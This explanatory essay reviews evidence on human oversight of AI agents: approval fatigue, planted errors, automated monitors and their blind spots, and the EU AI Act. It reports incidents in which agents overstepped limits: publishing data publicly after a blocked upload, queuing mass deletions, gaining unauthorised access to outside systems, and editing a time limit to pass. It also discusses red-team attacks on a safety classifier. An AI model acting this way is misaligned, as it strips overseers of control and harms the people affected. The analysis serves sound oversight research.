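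Oversight may also have moved to an earlier stage. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

One reason could be that plans are easier to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most permission requests show only a raw command on a single line, which is less informative than a plan or a display of what would change in a file. Some requests don't contain the information needed to judge them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about actions that look harmless on their own but complete something the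 user would have forbidden.

In the rule that a check is worth making when pqL > c, q is low for an uninformative request. If users can learn almost nothing about what a command will do by reading it, not reading it is fairly sensible. But Anthropic's testers don't have this excuse, because their commands were clearly dangerous.

The gap between 39% and 3% doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, either. A plan covers many steps, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If each step has an independent 3% chance of drawing an objection, a user would reject a 16-step plan 39% of the time. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as changing their minds or preferring another approach. The 39% figure does show that people don't approve everything by reflex.

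Some users have clearly dropped oversight rather than moved it elsewhere. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active users of its command-line version have set a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of these users' rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak review by the user had contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a request that didn't reveal what the command would do. One request, for example, showed only the instruction to run a setup script, and the damaging code was inside the script. The paper covers only reported failures, so it doesn't show how risky it is to switch off approval requests.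 Some of the users had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of requests in a session.

People also seem to be less involved when the work is harder. Anthropic studied agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Another AI model made these judgements, and it couldn't see any later review. Later review would be good enough for most of the work, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of almost a million.

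Reviewing the plan wouldn't necessarily catch those actions, because an agent can depart from its plan when something goes wrong. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude Code was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt. A person reviewing a plan to upload the report to the internal drive would have had no reason to object.

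## Which remedies keep overseers effective?

The remedy with the best experimental support is letting people see the machine fail before a failure matters. Warning them that it might fail helps much less. Planting errors in their normal work is a good way to find out who is still watching, but whether this makes anyone watch better is less clear. Most of the experiments lasted a few hours, so we can't tell from them whether a remedy still works after a year without a failure.

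### Warnings and accountability

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, a computer aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check by opening the relevant readings. The researchers told all the students that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail before, nine (20%) followed the wrong diagnosis.

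The experiment shows that a warning isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a warning has no effect, because every student got one. In the longer sessions, students who had never seen a failure still opened 92% of the readings they needed, so they were mostly following their instructions.

Some of the errors had little to do with how much people checked. Across the whole experiment, 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading that would have shown it was wrong. Four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw, like the operators Bainbridge described, who write down numbers without noticing what they are. Telling these students to check more would not have helped.

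Making people answer for their decisions may work better. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. They propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of an AI company's research or code, much of which an AI may have written, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI. If nobody could explain the important parts, work that depended on it would stop until somebody could. People who expect to be questioned about a program have a reason to read it, but the proposal is untested, and an audit of understanding wouldn't directly show whether people catch errors.

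### Letting people see the machine fail

The other 44 students in the spacecraft experiment got a wrong diagnosis at both the start and the end of their session. Only two of them (4.5%) followed the later one. There were only 11 errors in total, so the true difference between the groups could be much smaller than it looks. The students' trust fell sharply after a failure and recovered slowly. It made no clear difference whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, so a single failure seems to matter much more than several successes.

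People can experience that failure safely in training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 students learned to run a similar simulation, and the researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they found out. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes. The aid missed two faults in that time and gave a wrong diagnosis at the end.

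| Failure in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had also seen missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| First fault with no alarm | 80% missed it | 18% missed it |
| Second fault with no alarm | 22% missed it | 18% missed it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters followed it | About three-quarters followed it |

The students who had only been warned caught up after one real failure. That's acceptable if the first failure is harmless, but pilots and plant operators are trained because the first failure may cause harm.

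The bottom row is more worrying. People who had seen the aid miss faults learned to look for missed faults, but they did not check its diagnoses any more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse from an earlier experiment, where trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely when the aid raised no alarm. So trainers probably have to stage every kind of failure they want people to catch. This is easy for the kinds they know about, but it will help much less with an AI system whose failures are scattered, or with a fault that nobody has thought of.

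Training that includes automation failures seems to reduce some errors, at least on the same day, which qualifies the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training can't prevent automation bias.

### Giving the work back

Returning the task to people now and then is another way to keep them involved. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people spent three half-hour sessions watching an automated engine display while also steering and managing fuel. In the middle of the second session, one group had to watch the engine without the computer for ten minutes. A second group had to do so only if they had been monitoring badly. The rest kept the automation throughout.

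Everyone caught few of the computer's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that could be given a period of manual work caught significantly more after it.

It isn't obvious why doing the task by hand helps. The practice may restore a person's feel for the task. But someone working by hand also meets every fault, including those the computer would have fixed, so the benefit may come simply from being reminded that faults happen. If so, staged failures might work just as well, even for people who can't do the task themselves.

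Having overseers periodically take back work from the automation helps only if they can do that work. Doing so for ten minutes in every 90 also gives up a ninth of the time the automation was supposed to save. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, and said that if this seemed laughable, the operator must have simulator practice instead.

Scheduled practice without the machine is a slower version of the same idea, meant to preserve skill more than attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI regularly do the underlying task unaided, or rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Nobody seems to know how much practice is enough. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors did about 47% of their examinations without AI in the three months after it was introduced. If they lost skill, practising that often didn't prevent it, though that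 much practice is also a reason to doubt that they lost any. Practice may also have to cover the exact skill an overseer will need, since most of Casner's pilots kept up their hand-flying and still navigated badly.

Practice on real cases can also harm someone. In the trial by Dominitz and colleagues, AI devices helped doctors find more adenomas, so a doctor who switches the device off to maintain their skills will probably miss a few that it would have helped them find. Practice on recorded examinations avoids this risk, but it doesn't train the doctor to steer the scope.

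### Planting errors

Airports have planted fake threats for screeners to find on a large scale for years. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener flags a bag as suspicious, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback that they would otherwise almost never get.

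Projected threats measure screeners' performance fairly well. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared 728 screeners' scores on 1.2 million projected threats at a European airport with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose projected-threat score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. The covert tests were harder, though, so a screener who catches 90% of projected threats will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

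An employer needs a lot of planted errors to judge one person. Let r be the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, with the rest due to luck. If the employer plants k times as many errors, the share becomes

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

At this airport, about 100 images per screener gave an r of 0.7 while the images were still challenging. Four times as many would raise it to about 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. Later, once screeners were catching more than 90% of the images, their scores bunched together and an r of 0.7 required 189 images.

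If a programmer reviews 50 requests from an AI agent each day and 2% of them are planted, that's one planted request a day, so collecting 100 would take about five months of working days. A company that only wants to know whether its overseers as a group are paying attention can find out much faster. Anthropic learned a lot from one planted command per tester because it had more than a thousand testers.

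The evidence that planting errors improves detection is weaker. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets more often, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having each image screened twice. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls the effect of rarity "particularly stubborn". At the European airport, screeners caught a growing share of the planted images over four years, but they may just have become more familiar with the images.

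Planted errors have to look like real ones, and this is hard to achieve even for guns and knives. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with threats projected into them. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners could learn to spot bad projections rather than real threats.

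Feedback can also mislead. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who has only seen projected threats may assume a bag is safe when the system reports that it added no threat. Someone overseeing an AI agent could make the same mistake by treating every odd request as a test.

Bainbridge objected to a cruder version of this remedy, which makes the computer fail more often to keep the operator alert. She argued that the operator would stop trusting the computer. She cites a study in which people did worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the aid was extra work. Airports avoid some of this distrust by planting the threats in the bags and then immediately telling screeners they were planted. A company that plants errors in an agent's work would also need to disclose them immediately, and make sure that a planted command does nothing if someone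 approves it.

### Deciding before the machine does

People who see a machine's answer tend to use it as the starting point for their own judgement. An employer can prevent this by making them record their judgement before they see the answer. In an experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this kind of forced thinking reduced overreliance on AI advice, but that people liked systems less when they required it.

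The drawback is that the person has to do the work. This may be fine for a doctor looking at one scan, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that has just written 2,000 lines of code. People who judge correctly on their own can also still make the wrong decision. The trainees in the breast-imaging experiment sometimes read an image correctly and then followed the AI's wrong estimate.

Overseers can check work with less effort if they decide in advance what a right answer would have to look like. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on its own research tasks. In one task, an agent had to work out when a walking fruit fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has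 gone wrong.

This check takes seconds and doesn't require redoing the analysis, but it would miss subtler errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible.

### Fewer and better requests for approval

An overseer who gets fewer requests can spend longer on each, and there is now some evidence on what a good request should contain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested four request designs on 80 volunteers, who each approved or refused 12 actions by an agent. Half the actions broke a rule the user had set. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file it has built from the raw invoices.

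| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary may have helped further, but the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. People also refused slightly more legitimate actions as the requests became more detailed. Each person made only 12 decisions, half of them about forbidden actions, so nobody had time to develop approval fatigue or reason to expect harmless requests.

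Fuller requests take longer to read, so there need to be fewer of them. An overseer who spends 16.3 seconds on each of 100 short requests could read only 49 of the fullest ones in the same time. Using the experiment's figures, she would stop 45% of forbidden actions with the short requests. With the full ones, she would stop 76% of the forbidden actions she saw and none of the rest. Switching to full requests is therefore worthwhile only if those 49 include at least 59% of the forbidden actions (0.45 / 0.76). Picking the 49 at random would make oversight worse. An agent that asks only before deleting files, spending money or sending data elsewhere would probably do much better than random selection.

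Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a sensible unit of work and then showing all its changes together. This should make it easier to see how the steps relate, but the review comes too late to prevent irreversible steps.

Reviewing only the result can also miss a faulty method that happens to produce a plausible answer. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent that had to average the speed of a group of flies used data from only one fly, and its answer was close enough to pass. The team found the error only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer. But a full record of an agent's work can be too long to read. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

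### What developers and employers could do

Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control how it works and be able to step in in time. They say companies mostly provide the last, through pause buttons and approval requests. They want developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and employers to give overseers enough time, access to records and the authority to stop an agent. Their fieldwork is good evidence of the problems, but they didn't test these solutions.

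Mitchell and colleagues give the longest list of remedies, sorted into six groups. Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from settings without AI agents.

| Group | Examples from the list | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Judging before seeing the AI's answer, answering questions at high-stakes moments | Judging first reduced overreliance in an experiment |
| Decision design | Fewer approvals, reviewing related changes together, automatic pre-checks | Fuller requests reduced unsafe approvals |
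| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, tracking review times and refusals | Scores on planted threats predicted results in covert tests |
| Training and exercises | Unaided practice, learning to evaluate AI output, noticing one's own fatigue | Seeing failures in training helped, but a 20-hour AI course left doctors easy to mislead |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Breaks reduced the vigilance decrement in laboratory tests |
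| Role design | Expert overseers who don't benefit from approval, no output targets | Accountability increased checking in an experiment |

Some of these remedies, such as scheduled breaks, don't require a tired overseer to realise that she is tired. Airport screeners, for example, typically change position about every 20 minutes. Teaching people to notice their own lapses seems less promising, because in the programming experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, people who missed a defect were about as confident as those who found it.

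Review times are easy to track but hard to interpret. If a programmer approves requests faster than she did last month, she may have stopped reading, or the agent may have improved enough for a quick look to be sensible. Planted errors can help distinguish these explanations. Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which could happen if developers train agents on users' approvals. They admit that all such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use it to judge people's performance. Overseers would then have a reason to improve their measured results without checking more carefully.

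### Letting another machine check

Because a machine doesn't get bored, it can check the ten-thousandth command as carefully as the first. Anthropic's classifier caught far more planted commands than people did. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which tracks the data that went into each file, detected 89% of 120 forbidden actions. When the monitor could block such actions, the rate at which one agent carried them out fell from 43% to 5%.

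Someone must still notice when the monitor itself isn't working, a difficulty Bainbridge saw with alarms. She thought operators might need "alarms on alarms", but someone would then have to notice when those failed too.

The person who backs up an automated monitor has an even harder job. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one action out of 100 and a monitor catches 90% of these. Someone who reviews the actions that the monitor allows will find a mistake in about one of every 1,000, and people are bad at finding things that rare. The monitor is still well worth having, because even if the person catches nothing, only one action in 1,000 goes wrong. Without the monitor, the person would have to catch 90% of the mistakes to do as well.

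This assumes that the monitor also catches 90% of the mistakes that matter most. It may not if it shares the agent's blind spots, for example because the same company trained both on similar data. Suppose 90% of the agent's mistakes are slips, such as a wrong file name, and the other 10% come from misunderstanding what the user wants. The monitor catches 99% of the slips but only 10% of the misunderstandings, because it tends to misunderstand the user in the same way as the agent.

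Overall, the monitor catches 90% of mistakes (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.1), but about 91% of the mistakes it misses are misunderstandings. A second monitor of the same kind would catch few of them, while the user, who knows what she meant, might notice them easily. A company that tested its monitor only with planted slips would measure a 99% catch rate and never discover the problem.

Planted failures are still the easiest way to test an automated monitor, because it can't get annoyed by the tests or hear about them from coworkers. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for companies to direct an AI to sabotage their research and see whether their oversight systems catch it. To find failures that nobody thought to plant, people would also have to review a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed. This is slow, because if one allowed action in 1,000 is harmful,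 a reviewer who never misses anything would need to read about 3,000 allowed actions to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

A monitor should also make it obvious when it can't do its job. The one that tracks files returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete, and in the tests it also blocked actions that got this result. This follows Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously, unlike the GPS unit on the *Royal Majesty*, which failed almost silently.

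### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

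These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

The main criticism is that knowing about automation bias doesn't enable people to resist it. The experiments support this, since the students who followed the spacecraft aid's wrong diagnosis knew it could be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can do it at each decision. Bodkin and colleagues add that Article 14 doesn't specify how well overseers must understand the system.

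The criticism is a little unfair to the Act as a whole, because Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But neither article requires anyone to measure whether the overseers catch errors.

EU rules require more training for airport screeners who catch too few of the projected threat images. At many airports, these screeners can return to screening only after passing a test, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues. A similar rule for AI would be much harder to write. People agree on what a gun looks like, and the airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two libraries of about a thousand threat images each. But a company that uses AI to rank job applicants would first have to establish which rankings are wrong.

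## Does this predict weaker oversight as AI becomes more capable?

Yes, in the sense that people will probably catch a smaller share of a more capable AI's failures if they mostly see it succeed. Whether more harm gets past them also depends on how fast failures become rarer, how much more work people give the AI, and how much damage each failure can do. No published study seems to have measured how well people detect failures from one generation of AI models to the next, so each part of the prediction has to be tested separately.

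### The prediction in four premises

An opinion piece, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, states the prediction outright. It argues that better-performing AI can make oversight weaker, because a reviewer who hands over more of the work has less first-hand command of it. That argument is mostly about lost practice. A fuller version adds what human-factors research says about attention:

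1. As AI becomes more capable, it looks more reliable to the people who use it.
2. People check a system less when it looks reliable, and they lose the skills they no longer practise.
3. They also give the system more authority, such as permission to act without asking.
4. The failures that remain are rarer, harder to see and more costly.

Premises 1 and 2 would be enough to lower the detection rate. Total harm would rise only if premises 3 and 4 outweighed the benefit of fewer failures.

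### Does more capable AI look more reliable?

This effect usually does predict weaker oversight when the tasks stay the same. In 2023 the best AI system solved under 5% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real faults in open-source software. Leading systems now solve over 90% of a human-checked set of those problems, according to the World Economic Forum. Someone who kept giving AI the same problems would have seen it go from failing at nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

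But people give better systems harder work. Suppose a programmer uses an AI only for simple jobs, and it fails on 1% of them. Its successor fails on 0.1% of simple jobs and 10% of hard ones, which the programmer would never have given to the old system. If half the jobs are now hard, the new system fails on about 5% of them all. Although it is better at both kinds of job, the programmer sees a failure rate about five times as high and has good reason to check its work more.

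People seem to respond to the failures they see. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people could use an AI to make diagrams. The AI made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and people who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy tasks didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, which surprised the researchers. So an AI that sometimes fails at something simple may not make its users especially wary. However, the experiment measured how much people used the AI, not how carefully they checked it.

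A system can also look more reliable because its failures have become less visible. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared language models released between 2020 and 2023. The early models often gave no usable answer to questions they couldn't handle. Later models got more questions right, but they also gave plausible wrong answers where an earlier model would have given none. Users have to check these answers to find the errors, whereas they notice a missing answer immediately.

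The same researchers asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct. Participants reliably caught wrong answers only on easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. Most participants weren't experts and the models are long out of date, so the study is weak evidence of how often a specialist would accept an error from a current model.

Premise 1 therefore seems most likely to hold for someone who uses each new model for the same kind of work, such as preparing invoices. It is much weaker for people who keep giving the AI the hardest tasks it can do.

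### Does looking reliable reduce checking and skill?

Laboratory evidence suggests that people probably check a more reliable system less when they have other work to do, though nobody knows how steeply checking falls as reliability rises. Something similar may now be happening at AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. The researcher says they now have little choice but to ask another copy of the model to read it. This is one person's impression, but it matches the change that premise 2 describes.

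Bodkin and colleagues also studied code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of comments human reviewers made per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of its original level for changes with no detected AI use, and to 36% for changes with it. Over the same period, people continued to review about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use.

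The increase in the volume of code may explain the drop in comments per line better than complacency does. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code at the end of the period as at the start. If comments per line fell to between 36% and 46% of the old rate, comments per contributor stayed about the same or rose slightly (2.8 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0 and 2.8 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3). This estimate is very rough because the figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, but it suggests that reviewers were giving about as much attention as before and spreading it over far more code. They may also have found less to criticise.

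Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. If so, review can become less thorough even if nobody trusts the machine more.

The effect on skill is harder to test, because skills can take months or years to fade and companies release new models every few months. Many of today's overseers learned their jobs before AI could do them. A study that compared how well they supervise two successive models would probably find little deskilling, even if ten years of using AI would cause a lot.

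### Do people give more capable AI more authority?

Anthropic notes that developers give agents more tools, and more permission to make decisions without human input, as the agents become more capable. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest sessions without human involvement have become much longer, with some users letting the agent work for more than 40 minutes.

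Users also loosen the agent's permissions. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, according to Anthropic. The share who had written their own rules letting some commands run unasked was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. (Such rules stay in place until someone removes them, so that share would tend to grow even if the agent never improved.)

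People can hand over authority for reasons other than trust. At the software company Gusto, constant requests for approval were pushing engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. They were handing over authority because they were tired of being asked, and they might have done the same with a less reliable agent. Premise 3 can therefore be true even where premise 1 is false. That combination is worse for safety than the one in the prediction, because the agent gains authority that its reliability doesn't justify.

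### Are the remaining failures harder to see and more costly?

The best evidence that better models make subtler errors comes from AI checkers, not human ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge each other's solutions without seeing the right answers. One checker rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. The researchers compared the models on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap didn't arise just because the stronger model's errors came from harder problems.

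Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which revealed their errors. A stronger model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looked sound.

In this example, the checker's miss rate rose 2.6-fold, from 32% to 83%. The stronger model would leave fewer uncaught errors only if it made less than about 39% as many errors as the weaker one (0.32 / 0.83). That's a demanding condition, but a much better model could easily meet it.

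People might notice different things than an AI checker would. The closest human evidence is in *EduPanel* (2026), where education experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 55% of the ratings that were four points off, 41% of those three points off and 29% of those two points off. So if developers fix the big errors first, overseers will probably catch a smaller share of the rest. But small errors usually do less harm, so missing a larger share of them isn't necessarily bad.

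There is little sign that capability alone makes failures more harmful. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke the rules much less often in simulated customer service, and that most violations were of low or moderate severity. Each company's most capable models followed the rules best.

The damage a failure can do depends mostly on what the system is allowed to do. In a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Anthropic's automated check stopped it. A chatbot that can only answer questions couldn't have done this, however badly it misunderstood the user. So the "more costly" part of premise 4 follows mainly from premise 3.

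### How AI differs from an autopilot

An autopilot keeps a few quantities, such as altitude and heading, close to values the pilot has chosen, and the pilot can check the instruments against those values. AI often produces long documents or programs that have no single correct version to check against. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents take actions faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that several agents working together can fail because one didn't pass on information another needed.

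Passi and Singh say the main difference is discretion, because people who delegate work to an agent also let it choose the method. Their example is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An autopilot that fails to hold an altitude doesn't change the pilot's instructions to make the new altitude count as correct. Someone supervising an agent has to check how it reached its goal as well as whether it did.

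A serious failure can also go unnoticed for months when there are many records to check. In 2026 Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of security tests, because there were too many for people to read. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but it missed a set of relevant records. In August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator, staff came across the missed records, which contained a fourth incident from January.

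Other differences make an AI overseer's job easier than a pilot's. A user can usually stop an agent while it is writing a program with almost no harm, read a record of what it did and restore the old files. The crew of Air France 447 had only minutes to work out what was happening, but in most AI work people have plenty of time to respond once they notice a problem, so the main difficulty is noticing it.

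### When more use outweighs better reliability

To get the total harm, we need to multiply the uncaught failures per task, p(1 − d), by the number of tasks, N, and the average loss from an uncaught failure, L:

Expected loss = N × p(1 − d) × L.

Total harm rises if N × L grows by a larger factor than p(1 − d) shrinks. For example, suppose a company replaces the agent that maintains its software with one that fails a fifth as often, so staff watch the new agent less closely. The company also gives it five times as much work and, for the first time, access to the live systems that customers use.

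| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month (N) | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Failure rate (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Share of failures that staff catch (d) | 60% | 30% |
| Average loss per uncaught failure (L) | $200 | $500 |
| Uncaught failures per month | 20 | 35 |
| Expected loss per month | $4,000 | $17,500 |

Uncaught failures per change, p(1 − d), fell by a factor of about 2.9, from 2% to 0.7%. But N × L grew by a factor of 12.5, so the company loses more than four times as much as before.

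Weaker oversight causes less than half of the new loss. If staff still caught 60% of failures, the company would lose $10,000 a month, so the drop in detection adds $7,500. The rest of the increase comes from using the agent more and for riskier work.

The company may still be making a good decision. If each change is worth $20, the new agent produces $100,000 of value a month instead of $20,000, and that increase is far more than the extra loss. The expected loss per change also falls slightly, from $4 to $3.50. A rise in total harm is concerning mainly when the people harmed don't share in the benefit, or when there is a small chance of a disaster that the average doesn't show.

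Real values for most of these quantities are hard to find. The growth in code that Bodkin and colleagues measured suggests N can nearly triple in just over two years. Anthropic reports that business users who let its automated check approve actions submit about 25% more code changes than other users. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for L.

### A first irreversible failure

An agent's record on work that people can undo is weak evidence of how it will do on work that they can't, partly because a user who can undo a mistake can try again. Suppose an agent gets a job right 90% of the time, its attempts are independent and the user always notices when it fails. If the user allows up to three attempts, 99.9% of jobs end well. After a year of this, the agent may seem almost perfect, but it would still fail one time in ten at a job that allows only one attempt.

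Another reason is that disasters may be too rare to appear in the record. Suppose one in 10,000 of the software company's uncaught failures costs $50 million and the others still average $500. The true average loss is then about $5,500 per uncaught failure, eleven times the average the company would see before its first disaster. At 35 uncaught failures a month, the first disaster would come after about 24 years on average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good on average.

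Spot checks don't help much with failures this rare. If one piece of work in 10,000 is faulty, an auditor would need to check about 23,000 pieces at random for a 90% chance of finding a faulty one.

A system's track record doesn't help overseers if it comes from conditions unlike those the system will face. An agent that has never had permission to delete backups has a perfect record of not deleting them, but overseers can't infer from this what it would do with permission. Where a system fails might also depend on what overseers check.

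Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed the remaining planes. The crashes were irreversible for the people aboard, but each destroyed only one aircraft, so the industry survived to learn from it. Similarly, if an AI agent wiped one company's data, other companies could remove their own agents' permission to delete data.

People can't rely on learning from accidents if the first failure is so widespread that little remains to protect. This is easier to imagine with AI than with planes. After a crash, an airline can ground its other planes, but thousands of organisations can use the same AI model, so one flaw could harm them all on the same day, before anyone has investigated it. To prevent failures on that scale, people would have to learn from near misses, tests and analysis. If those aren't good enough, Bainbridge's advice about plants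 with unacceptable failures seems right, and nobody should build the system.

### When careless approvals become training data

Poor oversight could also make later models harder to oversee. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could turn into a feedback loop:

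1. A tired overseer approves an agent's plans without reading them properly.
2. The developer treats the approvals as evidence that the plans were good.
3. Training makes the agent produce more plans of the kind that people approve easily, with confident summaries and fewer awkward details.
4. Those plans are easier to skim, so overseers read them even less carefully.

Nobody has to intend this. It can happen whenever developers reward approval and people approve things for reasons other than quality.

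The training signal could weaken if fewer people read plans before deciding whether to approve them. Suppose people who read a plan approve 95% of good ones and 20% of bad ones, while people who don't read it approve everything. If 80% of people read the plans, good plans are approved 96% of the time and bad ones 36%, a gap of 60 percentage points. If only 10% read them, the figures are 99.5% and 92%, and the gap shrinks to 7.5 points. A confident tone that raised approval by 10 points would then affect approval more than the plan's quality would.

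Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened. Their best supporting evidence is that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, which suggests that people can give high ratings for the wrong qualities. But Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so their approvals must still carry some information about what they want.

Developers also increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues think this makes human feedback less likely to correct a model's faults. That may be true, but using AI feedback also weakens the loop, because careless human approvals have less influence on training. The loop is easiest to break where a developer has an independent measure of quality, such as whether a program still works a month later.

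### The case against the prediction

The strongest objection is that human detection may stop mattering much, because AI can do the checking. Anthropic's classifier, which caught far more planted commands than people did, performed as well late in a session as early on. It can also be improved quickly. The AI safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking it with synthetic examples and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Across all the attacks, including ones Anthropic had never seen, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Such an update benefits every user of a classifier at once, whereas no one has found a way to improve the attention of a million people in a few weeks.

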